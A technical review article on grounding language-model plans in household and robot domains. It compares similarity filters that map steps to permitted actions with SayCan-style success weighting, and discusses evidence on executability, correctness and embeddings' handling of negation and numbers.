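# Constraining language-model plans with domain knowledge: similarity filters, success filters and retrieval

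## What it means for a model's plan to be grounded

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. People use these models to write plans. Given a request like "heat a mug and put it on the coffee table", the model lists steps for a household robot, a web browser or a company's software to carry out. A plan is grounded when the robot or software can do each step in its current surroundings, and the steps together achieve what the person asked for. Models often write plans that don't meet both conditions.

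Since about 2020, researchers have tried to reduce these failures by adding knowledge of one domain, such as a kitchen or a database, to planning. A similarity filter keeps, replaces or rejects a proposed step based on how close its meaning is to permitted steps or stated constraints. A success filter ranks, keeps or rejects steps based on what worked in past runs. Both names are descriptive, and most papers use their own. Other methods retrieve permitted steps and worked examples for the prompt, check steps against written rules, or reuse records of successful runs.

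The planning problem is older than language models. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of possible world states, the available actions, a function that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

### Why a likely sentence need not be a possible action

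A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. A step such as "take the mug from the microwave" is a series of these choices, each likely given the ones before it, and nothing in the loop checks whether the microwave door is open. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025, revised 2026) contrasts this with a symbolic planner, a search program that evaluates the constraints and effects of actions as it builds a plan. A language model may well have learned that opening tends to come before taking, and a model that reasons in writing can keep track of the door in words, but no part of the procedure forces the plan to open the door first.

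The training text adds another difficulty, because people write for other people and leave out obvious steps. Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) point out in *VirtualHome* that a person explaining how to watch television will mention the set and the sofa but not picking up the remote control or sitting down. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this reporting bias in *Embodied Agent Interface*. For the task "serve a meal", every model they tested set the goal of a chicken on the table, which was the likely everyday wording, but the simulator required a chicken on a plate.

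### Two simulated homes and a language for rules

Much of the evidence on grounding comes from two simulated households. VirtualHome, from 2018, represents an activity as a program in which each step names one action and the objects it applies to. For example, the program for "Watch TV" is to walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, and watch. Crowd workers wrote 2,821 of these programs, with 11.6 steps on average, and a 3D simulator animates the most common actions. The human-written programs are an imperfect standard for judging plans. Puig and colleagues had other workers rate 100 of them, and the raters judged 64% complete, 28% missing a minor step, and 8% missing a crucial one.

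*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs a text game with a 3D simulator of the same rooms. Its tasks cover six types of chore, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. The agent reads a description of the room and issues commands such as "open microwave 1". When a command fails, the game returns only "Nothing happens". Papers commonly report results on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks in rooms the agent did not see in training.

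The rules of ALFWorld are written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation from 1998. For every action an author lists the preconditions, meaning what must be true beforehand, and the effects. A simplified rule for opening something looks like this:

```
(:action open
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (and (at player ?r) (openable ?r) (closed ?r))
  :effect (and (open ?r) (not (closed ?r))))
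```

With a full set of such rules, a planner can search for a plan, and a much simpler program can test a plan that someone else wrote.

### Three errors with one mug

Suppose the robot is standing in front of a closed microwave with the mug inside, and it is asked to heat the mug and put it on the coffee table. A good plan in ALFWorld's vocabulary is to open the microwave, take the mug, heat the mug with the microwave, go to the coffee table, and put the mug on it.

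A model might write "microwave the mug for two minutes", which is good English but not a valid command in ALFWorld, where the verb is "heat". An invented step, tool or name like this is called a hallucinated step. The same problem occurs with objects. *TaskGround* (2026) describes models that, given the inventory of a whole house, write placeholder strings instead of valid object identifiers.

Or the model might begin with "take the mug from the microwave". The command and the mug both exist, but the microwave door is shut, so the command's precondition fails and nothing happens.

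The model might also write a plan to open the microwave, take the mug, go to the coffee table and put the mug on it. Every command succeeds, but the mug on the table is cold, so the plan can be executed without achieving the goal.

Li and colleagues measured how often each type of error occurred in 18 models from 2024. In VirtualHome, 2.0% of GPT-4o's action sequences contained a hallucination, and 15.1% failed because they lacked a step needed to satisfy a precondition. The simulator could run 81.3% of the sequences to the end, but only 71.5% achieved the task, so about one in ten ran to the end without achieving it. Hallucination was the error that varied most between models, occurring in 17.0% of sequences for Claude 3 Opus and 2.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

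Errors that raise no alarm are difficult to filter out. On 100 cooking tasks, *SIMMER* (2026) separates immediate failures, which stop the plan, from latent failures, which let it run but spoil the dish or make it unsafe. Latent failures affected between 29% and 52% of plans, depending on the model. Across six models, an average of 7.2% of plans had neither kind of failure. A physical version of the mug task can also cause trouble. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) records one run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door, but used all 24 of its rounds without finishing.

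### Executability and plan correctness

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, defined two separate measures. Executability is the share of plans that the system can parse and run without breaking a precondition. Plan correctness is whether carrying out the plan would achieve the goal. For example, a program that makes the robot wander around the house is perfectly executable but almost never correct. Instructions that one person writes for another are probably correct, but the simulator can't run them because their format is ambiguous and they leave out steps such as opening the fridge. Early language-model plans had a similar problem. In 2022, people judged about 78% of the largest GPT-3 model's VirtualHome plans correct, while the simulator could run about 8%.

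Correctness is the harder of the two to measure. No program can decide in general whether a list of steps amounts to "make breakfast", so Huang and colleagues asked ten people to vote yes or no on each plan. They also scored overlap with human-written programs, but a plan with low overlap may still be good, since two people's programs for the same task never overlapped by more than 0.489 on a scale from 0 to 1.

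Where the rules and the goal are in PDDL, software can settle both questions. Armony and colleagues did this with plans that models generated between June and September 2026. Their success rate counts only plans that run and also reach the goal, so it can never exceed executability. In a domain called Satellite, about scheduling observations from orbit, the two figures came far apart:

| Model | Plans that run | Plans that run and reach the goal |
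|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 97% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59% | 0% |

Changing the prompt also moved the executability and success rates in different directions. When prompts had the model track the state as it planned, 96% of plans in the same domain were executable and 17% succeeded, compared with 65% and 57% for a prompt in PDDL. These percentages somewhat overstate the models' performance because they exclude 5,479 of the 16,000 plans expected across all domains. Armony and colleagues discarded those because the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the software could not parse.

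Agents trained in ALFWorld already choose executable actions nearly every time, so they have little left to gain from improving executability. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), the baseline agent satisfied preconditions in 98.0% of its actions and finished 89.1% of its tasks. The new agent satisfied them in 97.4% of its actions but finished 95.3% of its tasks, mainly because it wasted fewer moves. In *TSBPO* (2026), an agent with 99.17% valid actions solved 127 of the 134 games in unseen rooms. These high scores are weaker evidence of planning ability than they seem, since *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed search order, plus one observed fact per container, is enough to solve ALFWorld.

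### Measuring likeness of meaning

If a model writes "warm up the mug" and the robot only accepts "heat mug", a program has to detect that the two phrases have similar meanings. It usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Huang and colleagues computed each phrase's embedding by averaging the vectors that a small language model produces for the phrase's tokens. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

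Suppose "warm up the mug" has the embedding (3, 4), "heat mug" has (4, 3) and "open drawer" has (4, −3). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To calculate it, we multiply the embeddings number by number, add the products, and divide by the product of the embeddings' lengths. All three lengths are 5. For the two heating phrases, the score is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. For "warm up the mug" and "open drawer", it is (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0, which means the embeddings are at a right angle. The score runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on length, so (6, 8) would get the same scores as (3, 4).

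A program that replaces the model's phrase with the highest-scoring permitted phrase would choose "heat mug", which removes the hallucinated step. But the score doesn't depend on the state of the kitchen, so "take the mug from the microwave" gets the same score whether the door is open or shut.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a plan is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the plan. A ten-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 0.99 increases this to about 90%, which is why a filter that removes a few bad steps can be worth using. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate plan length: with step accuracy p, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The chance falls to 50%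 after about 14 steps at 0.95 and 69 steps at 0.99.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Sinha and colleagues tested them on a task that needed no planning, in which models were given a dictionary of words and numbers and asked to keep a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first step became less accurate as the task went on. Without written reasoning, the best open model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Long inputs explained part of the decline. The models' own mistakes also made later mistakes more likely, since accuracy at turn 100 dropped further when the experimenters planted wrong answers in the history. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and in 2025 GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

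Armony and colleagues found that 38.9% of all plans, and 58.3% of the invalid ones, broke a rule at the first action. If every action carried a 39% risk, only about 1% of nine-step plans would run to the end, but between 15% and 71% did, depending on the domain. Errors evidently cluster, with some combinations of model, prompt and task going wrong immediately and others hardly at all, so the formula, which multiplies an average step accuracy by itself, is a rough guide at best.

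### Where a constraint can act

Domain knowledge can first constrain a plan in the prompt, before the model generates anything. Aghzal and colleagues describe the common practice of listing the possible actions and adding examples of solved tasks; retrieval is one way to choose what to list. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) names ten skills in its prompt, such as "open [object]". This discourages invented commands, but the model must still work out whether a door is shut. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) lists, at every step, only the actions available in the current state. ALFWorld papers call these "admissible actions", though elsewhere the term covers everything on the robot's fixed list. A model that picks from the narrower list cannot choose an action whose preconditions are unmet, but it can still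 fail the task, for example by delivering a cold mug when asked for a hot one.

A list of candidate commands can give an agent information about its environment. For example, an entry for taking the mug from the microwave reveals where the mug is. Shridhar and colleagues first trained agents with such lists and found that the agents had learned no preconditions, and none succeeded when moved to the 3D simulator. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by hiding the list and reporting only that an action succeeded or, briefly, why it failed.

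A program can change the model's choice of action during generation. It can score every permitted action by combining the model's probability with either cosine similarity or an estimate of how likely the action is to succeed, then take the action with the highest score. It can also block any token that would begin an invalid command. These methods need access to the model's probabilities, or at least to several candidate steps.

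After a model writes a plan, a checker can accept, reject or repair it. Some repairs are very simple. When a command failed, Shridhar and colleagues' agent tried up to five alternative wordings until one worked, and the executor in *TaskGround* follows a rule that inserts a missing "open" before a "grab". Supplying a missing goal is harder because the checker needs an independent account of what the person wanted.

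The last point at which a plan can be grounded is between tasks. A system can store the trajectory of a finished run (its observations, actions and results in order) and retrieve it when a similar request arrives. The model does not change, but its next plan starts from a record of what worked in an earlier setting, such as a kitchen, that may not resemble the current one.

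## Replacing each step with the most similar permitted action, from 2022

In January 2022, the largest GPT-3 model could write household plans that people mostly judged correct, but VirtualHome could run very few of them. Huang and colleagues tried to make more of the plans runnable by replacing each step the model writes with the permitted action closest to it in meaning. This method doesn't require retraining the model or writing translation rules by hand.

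### Matching a step to a list

The method starts with a list of every step the VirtualHome simulator accepts. VirtualHome has 42 verbs, such as "walk", "grab" and "switch on", and pairing them with the objects they allow gives 47,522 steps. Each step has a plain English wording, so "walk to living room" stands for the command `[WALK] <living_room> (1)`. A planning model, either GPT-3 or OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, writes phrases, and a much smaller embedding model compares them with the list. Neither model is trained further.

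The prompt contains one solved task with its program, which the software also picks by similarity, and then the name of the new task. From there the software runs a loop:

1. The planning model writes up to ten alternative phrases for the next step only.
2. The software scores every permitted action against every phrase.
3. It adds the highest-scoring action, in the list's own wording, to both the plan and the prompt.
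4. It stops when the best score falls below a threshold, when more than half of the phrases are empty, or when the plan reaches a maximum length.

The score of a permitted action *a* is

```
score(a) = max over phrases p of [ cos(p, a) + β × L(p) ]
```

Here cos(p, a) is the cosine similarity between the phrase and the action, and L(p) is the phrase's mean log-probability, which is the average of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. L(p) is 0 if every token has probability 1, and becomes more negative as the phrase becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues set the weight β to 0.3. Without the L(p) term, a strange suggestion that matched a permitted action word for word would always get the highest score.

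With the list's wording in the prompt, the model continues from "switch on TV" instead of its own "open TV", so its later phrases tend to stay closer to what the simulator accepts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the task is "Watch TV", the plan so far is "walk to television", and the model generates two phrases for the next step.

| Phrase | Permitted action | Cosine similarity | Mean log-probability | Score |
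|---|---|---|---|---|
| open TV | switch on TV | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| open TV | open curtains | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 |
| turn on the television set | switch on TV | 0.95 | −1.2 | 0.95 − 0.36 = 0.59 |

"Switch on TV" wins with 0.65. If the threshold is 0.4, the software adds it to the plan and asks for the next step.

Suppose the task is "Brush teeth", and after "walk to bathroom" the model writes "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". That step combines several actions, and VirtualHome has "wash" and "scrub" but no "brush". The closest permitted action might be "grab toothbrush", with a similarity of 0.55 and a mean log-probability of −0.6, for a score of 0.37. That is below the threshold, so the plan ends after "walk to bathroom".

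Lowering the threshold to 0 would let the plan continue, but it would turn the phrase into "grab toothbrush", which leaves out the brushing. Huang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Since the threshold applies to the whole score, it can also stop a plan when the match is perfect. A phrase with similarity 1.0 and mean log-probability −2.1 scores 0.37, which is below the 0.4 threshold.

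### What the replacement gained and lost

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 88 household tasks, chosen at random from 292. They ran the plans in seven simulated homes and had ten raters vote on whether the plans were correct.

| Source of plans | Executability | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B, own wording | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex 12B, steps replaced | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3 175B, own wording | 7.79% | 77.86% |
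| GPT-3 175B, steps replaced | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Human-written programs | 100% | 70.05% |

Executability rose by more than 60 percentage points for both models, while correctness fell by 10 points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3. The standard errors across raters were 5 to 9 points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Huang and colleagues' choice of settings may also have favored executability, because for each method they kept the run with the highest sum of executability and overlap with human programs, without using the raters' judgments.

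They found two main causes for the lost correctness. The embedding model was poor at reducing compound instructions, such as the toothbrush phrase, to a single action. Some plans also stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks certain actions and objects, so no permitted action was similar enough. The plan lengths are consistent with early stopping. GPT-3's plans averaged 9.7 steps in its own wording and 7.4 after replacement, compared with 9.7 for human programs. Codex's plans hardly changed in length, though, so early stopping probably matters less for that model.

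In one comparison, training on the domain avoided this trade-off by raising both scores. A smaller GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 25.87% for executability and 49.44% for correctness. After training on VirtualHome programs, it scored 66.07% and 64.92%. Its executability was still lower than that of the models with replaced steps.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured executability again:

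| Part removed | Codex 12B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.57% | 73.05% |
| Replacement with permitted actions | 31.49% | 36.04% |
| Choosing a similar task as the example | 50.86% | 60.82% |
| Replacing each step before the next one is written | 55.19% | 40.10% |

Executability drops by 33 points if GPT-3 writes the whole plan before the software translates any of it (last row). Overlap with human programs changed by no more than about 2 points in any of these tests.

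The choice of embedding model affected executability. With GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, the software averaged the lists for the words in a phrase, and executability was only about 47% for both planners. This average ignores word order, so "put cup on plate" and "put plate on cup" get identical embeddings. Four embedding models that read the whole phrase gave between 68% and 79%, and the largest of them was not reliably the best.

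More than a fifth of the translated plans still failed to run, even though every step was on the permitted list, because choosing steps by similarity does not account for the state of the home. GPT-2, a much weaker model, wrote plans that were 39.40% executable without any replacement, mostly by copying the example in the prompt regardless of the task.

### Rewriting or rejecting a step that does not match

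Nearest-action matching became a standard baseline, and the robot system SayCan used it as one later in 2022. Some newer systems keep the matching but handle failures differently. *AgentSense* (2025), which generates daily routines in VirtualHome to produce artificial sensor data, matches the model's words to the nearest terms in the simulator's vocabulary. When a step fails the check, the language model rewrites it using the surrounding steps, so one bad step doesn't end the routine.

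Other systems don't use similarity at all. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026), which generates training data for a system that infers what a robot's operator intends, accepts a language model's choice only if it is in the simulator's current set of candidates and is the kind of event requested. A motion planner then checks for collisions. A choice that only resembles a candidate counts as a failure, which is safer than guessing what the model meant but requires the model to choose from that set.

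### Comparing a step with a stated constraint

A similarity filter can also compare steps with a sentence in the prompt. Suppose a person adds "do not put metal in the microwave" to a request, and a program scores each proposed step by its cosine similarity to that sentence. "Put the metal fork in the microwave" would probably score high because it is about the same things, while the harmless "pour the soup into a bowl" would score lower. A filter that keeps high-scoring steps would then keep the violation. Rejecting those steps would block the violation, but it may also block "take the metal fork out of the microwave".

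Similarity matching works for a list of permitted actions because a step's resemblance to a listed action is a reason to use that action. It is unreliable for constraints because a step can closely resemble a constraint and still break it. Researchers have measured this weakness for negation, quantities and order. Their tests used news sentences, financial questions, stories and documents, so the evidence about robot plans is indirect, but the programs they tested compute similarity in the same way as those used for robot plans.

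### Negation

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a long sentence about university grants had a higher cosine similarity to its negation than to a minor rewording. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested this on a larger scale, using pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity and adding a negated version of one sentence in each pair. When people had rated the two original sentences as very different, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99.27% of cases. That may be reasonable, since the negation shares the sentence's topic. A better test of obedience is whether a model places a sentence closer to a true paraphrase than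 to a negation. Eight general-purpose models did so 77.25% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models did much worse on harder wording. In a test that combines negation with opposites, a model must match "not closed" with "open" to choose the correct paraphrase from three options. The eight models averaged 58.64%, but scores varied considerably between models. The older all-roberta-large-v1 scored 35.32%, close to the 33.33% expected from guessing, while gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a larger embedding model built on a language model, reached about 82%.

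Newer models still have trouble when the negation is inside a long document. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents so that each one contradicted a claim it had supported. They compared the scores that search programs gave to the original and edited versions. For the smallest edits, which changed less than 2% of the text, the embedding models Qwen3 and Jina scored the original higher in 58.1% and 56.3% of pairs. BM25, a much older method based on shared words, did so in 83.9%. BM25 doesn't represent negation, but changing a few words changes its word matches. One altered sentence probably moves the embedding of a long document very little, so Cao's sentence tests are closer to the short steps of a plan.

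One explanation is that embeddings contain information about negation but cosine similarity barely reflects it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that embed both text and images, adding "not" moved a text's embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. Ranking images by that direction alone put images without the named object above images with it about 70% of the time. But a shift of this size hardly affects the similarity score. If two embeddings have length 1 and are a distance *d* apart, their cosine similarity is 1 − d²/2, so a shift of 0.31 leaves a similarity of 0.95.

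As a remedy, Cao measured how much each number in the embedding helped to score paraphrases above negations, then gave the more helpful numbers more weight in the similarity calculation. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on the harder test rose from 59% to 74%, though one model, all-roberta-large-v1, reached only 45%. When Cao learned weights from simple negations, agreement with people's general similarity ratings fell by about one point, so Cao recommends using the weights only where negation matters.

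Researchers have also tried changing the embeddings or the query. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains embedding models further on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. *E-SENS* (2026) splits a search request into what the person wants and what they want to exclude, then lowers the score of results that match the excluded part. For the microwave constraint, it would penalize steps that match "metal in the microwave". This could also penalize taking the fork out, because that step mentions metal and the microwave too. The method also needs extra computation and depends on splitting the request correctly.

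Having a language model make the judgment doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

### Quantities and order

Checking a constraint such as "bake for no more than 30 minutes" requires comparing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the model should place the answer with a 20% stake closer to the question than the answer with a 5% stake. Average accuracy across number formats was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

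Embedding models built on language models did best, and results were highest for short decimals such as 0.8, where one model reached 74.2%. The average for four-digit whole numbers was 50.0%. The models also handled 8% and 0.08 differently, so rewriting a limit in another format could change which steps pass the filter. A program that extracts the number and compares it directly avoids this problem.

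Order is difficult for the more basic reason that cosine similarity is symmetric. The score between "rinse the plate" and "dry the plate" is the same whichever comes first, so a program that scores a plan by adding up the similarities of neighboring steps always gives the plan and its exact reverse the same total. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) tested this kind of scoring on five-sentence stories by choosing the order with the highest average similarity between neighbors. This method recovered the correct order for 0.8% of the stories, the same rate as guessing among the 120 possible orders.

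### Filtering action definitions in "Planning in the Dark"

*Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) also uses similarity to text that a person supplies, but applies it to the rules of the domain instead of the steps of a plan. A person describes each action in ordinary language, such as how a librarian picks up a book from a table, and a language model turns the description into a PDDL definition for a symbolic planner. One missing condition can leave the planner without a solution. In an earlier system of this kind, an expert needed about 59 rounds of corrections for one domain.

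To avoid relying on an expert, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn run several copies of the open-source model GLM, with settings that encourage varied output. Each copy defines every action, and the software mixes the definitions into complete sets. With ten copies and five actions, there are 10⁵ sets. Their 2024 preprint estimates a 95.2% chance that at least one set works, assuming each definition works with probability 0.05. But the calculation mistakenly uses 5¹⁰ sets, and the correct number gives about 3%. Even that is too high, because sets that share a faulty definition fail together. A working set requires at least one working definition of every action, and the chance of that is (1 − 0.95¹⁰)⁵, or about 1%. The experiments went far better, so 0.05 was probably too low.

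Before the software combines the definitions, the similarity filter embeds each one and the description it came from, and discards the definition if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. The software computes the similarity for correct pairs of descriptions and definitions from other domains, then sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them would pass. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn chose 80% and reported a threshold of 0.398 for the embedding model all-roberta-large-v1.

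The 80% guarantee holds only if the new definitions resemble the examples, and it doesn't limit how many wrong definitions pass. It also applies to each definition separately, so if five correct definitions each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all five pass only about a third of the time. The preprint's pseudocode, however, uses the 80th percentile of the similarity scores as the threshold, which would let through only about a fifth of the correct pairs. It is unclear which rule produced 0.398.

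All-roberta-large-v1 scored close to guessing in Cao's harder negation test, and this filter has to catch definitions in which one condition has been negated. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn therefore trained the model further on deliberately damaged definitions. They negated a condition (requiring that a block not be clear, for example, instead of clear), removed one, added a contradictory one, or swapped conditions between the preconditions and effects. After training, the model was much better at separating damaged definitions from correct ones, but little better at telling apart different actions from the same domain.

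With ten copies of GLM and detailed descriptions, the filter reduced 31,483 sets of definitions to 1,051. The share that gave the planner a solution rose from 10.9% to 23.0%, but the number of such sets fell by about 93%, from 3,419 to 242. The time saved was modest at this scale, since Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn report that a desktop processor can check up to 20,000 sets within two minutes. The filter would save more time in domains with more actions, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. A set that produces a plan may still misdescribe the domain, and they had no direct measure of whether the definitions were right.

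The software then ranks the plans by adding up the similarity scores of the definitions behind them. In one test, book 3 lay on book 1, book 2 was on the table, and the goal was a stack with book 1 on top, book 2 in the middle and book 3 at the bottom. The better plan, which scored 0.788, put book 2 on book 3 and then book 1 on book 2. Another plan, which scored 0.724, put book 1 on book 2 and then took book 2 from underneath it. The planner followed its rules correctly in both cases, but the rules behind the second plan allowed this impossible move. The ranking put the better plan first, although the scores measure only the definitions.

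Four people with PDDL experience ranked plans from three domains without knowing the source of each plan. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), reference plans averaged 1.79, the new system's plans 2.97, and Tree-of-Thought's plans 3.62. Tree-of-Thought has a language model write several plans and rate them. The new system used a symbolic planner as well as similarity scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scoring contributed. The new system had the better average, but Tree-of-Thought received more first places, six against four. In a dungeon game, the raters preferred Tree-of-Thought's plans even to the reference plan because the hero picked up a sword, which the task did not require.

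## Weighting each step by its chance of success, from 2022

Similarity matching ignores the state of the room. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, April 2022) introduced SayCan, a kitchen-robot planner that accounts for it. For each of the robot's skills, SayCan multiplies a language model's score by the estimated probability that the skill would succeed at that moment.

### Scoring a fixed list of skills

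A skill is a short behavior such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the table". Each one has a text description, a controller that moves the robot, and an estimate of its chance of success. The software uses a language model, Google's PaLM, to compute the probability of each description as the next step, rather than letting it write the plan freely. Since every candidate is on the robot's list of skills, the plan cannot contain a hallucinated step.

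The prompt is a dialogue with 17 solved requests, followed by the new request. The software multiplies the two scores for every skill, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. The software then adds that skill to the prompt and scores the whole list again in the new state of the room. The plan ends when "done" gets the highest product.

Suppose a person says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented.

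| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Using the language model's score alone, the robot would try to "pick up the sponge", and its gripper would close on nothing. The product is higher for "find a sponge". Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.9. Even if the model's score stayed at 0.5, the product would then be 0.45.

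### Why the two scores multiply

Let *q* be the probability that a skill succeeds in the current state, and *r* the probability that it is a right next step for the request. The chance that the skill makes progress has two parts:

```
P(progress) = q × P(progress if the skill succeeds)
            + (1 − q) × P(progress if the skill fails)
```

Ahn and colleagues assume that a skill makes progress with probability *r* if it succeeds and makes no progress if it fails. The second line is then zero, which leaves *q* × *r*.

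The assumption is reasonable for a missed grasp, but it doesn't account for harm. Failing to grip a sponge and dropping a glass both count as zero progress, although the second leaves broken glass on the floor. The language model's score is also only a proxy for *r*, because it measures how probable a particular wording is. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", can distort the score.

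### From rewards to probabilities

An affordance function estimates the probability that a skill will succeed in the current state. *Deep Affordance Foresight* (2020) defined an affordance as the set of states in which a skill is feasible, so a state was either in the set or not. SayCan instead uses a probability, which it can multiply by the language model's score.

The probability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It learns a value function, which estimates the total reward to expect from a given state. Suppose each run ends with a reward of 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the skill succeeds with probability *q*, the expected reward is 1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = *q*, so the value function is an affordance function.

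This holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and many systems discount them. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a skill that is certain to succeed in five steps would have a value of about 0.59.

Three people watched a video of each training run alongside its instruction, and the run earned a reward of 1 if at least two agreed that the robot had done what it was told. They also marked runs that were unsafe, disturbed unrelated objects or attempted something impossible, and Ahn and colleagues left these out when training the controllers. The data included 68,000 demonstrations, which operators recorded over 11 months by steering ten robots remotely. It also included 12,000 successful runs from the 276,000 that the robots made on their own.

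In the kitchen tests, though, only "pick up" used a learned value function. Ahn and colleagues trained that function in a simulator, but the arm was moved by a separate controller that had learned by imitating demonstrations. The function therefore estimated a different controller's chance of success. They also had to rescale its values by hand, setting values of 0.2 or less to 0 and values of 0.5 or more to 1, while a value of 0.35 became 0.5.

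The other success estimates were simple rules. Putting something down always scored 1, and "done" always scored 0.1. The score for going somewhere fell with distance, apparently reaching 0 only at 100 meters, so it would hardly vary within a kitchen. The results below are therefore stronger evidence for multiplying the two scores than for learning all the success estimates from data.

### The test in two kitchens

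Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions, which required anything from a single skill to more than ten steps. Three people judged each plan, and three judged a video of the robot carrying it out. Each counted as a success if at least two of the three judges approved. Most of the comparisons took place in a mock kitchen where the robot's skills had been trained.

| Method | Plans judged correct | Carried out successfully |
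|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Language model's scores without the success estimate | 67% | not tested |
| Free writing, then the most similar skill | 74% | not tested |

Nearest-skill matching, in the last row, is close to the method Huang and colleagues published in January 2022. It did better than the language model's scores alone, so restricting the model to a fixed list did not improve the plans by itself. Adding the success estimate did improve them, though SayCan's lead over nearest-skill matching is only about ten plans out of 101, and chance may explain some of it.

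Two further comparisons left out the planning model. When the robot's controller received the whole request directly, it completed none of the 101 tasks. When the software picked the skill or sequence of skills whose embedding was closest to the request, the robot completed 60% of the single-skill requests and none of the others, for 9% overall.

The estimate mattered most in the 11 instructions that Ahn and colleagues call embodiment tasks, which test whether a plan accounts for the robot's starting position. For example, an instruction to put a Coke can on the far counter needs a different first step if the robot is at the table with an empty gripper than if it is already at the counter holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these tasks correctly, compared with 18% for the language model's scores alone and 36% for nearest-skill matching. These 11 instructions account for about five of the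 17 plans that SayCan gained over the language model alone.

By contrast, when a request spelled out the steps, nearest-skill matching got all 15 plans right and SayCan got 14. PaLM received only text, so the success estimate was the main source of information about the room. Any description of the scene might have produced some of the same gain.

### What a success estimate cannot repair

Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of SayCan's planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance functions. The language model often ended long tasks too early, for instance after bringing one object out of two. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". A success estimate cannot correct that mistake and may even make it more likely, because an apple is easy to pick up and so gets a high score. In a few examples, Ahn and colleagues got the right result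 by having the model write a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills.

A better language model removed some of these errors. SayCan planned 84% of the tasks correctly with PaLM and 70% with FLAN, an older and smaller model. But both versions scored 64% on the embodiment tasks. This fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that failures on those tasks generally came from wrong affordance scores.

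A correct plan can also fail when the robot carries it out. In 21 trials with drawers, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them, often because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. The success estimate couldn't predict these failures because it was a rule that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawer. SayCan also had no reliable way to react when a skill failed despite a high estimate.

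### Weighting words as the model writes them

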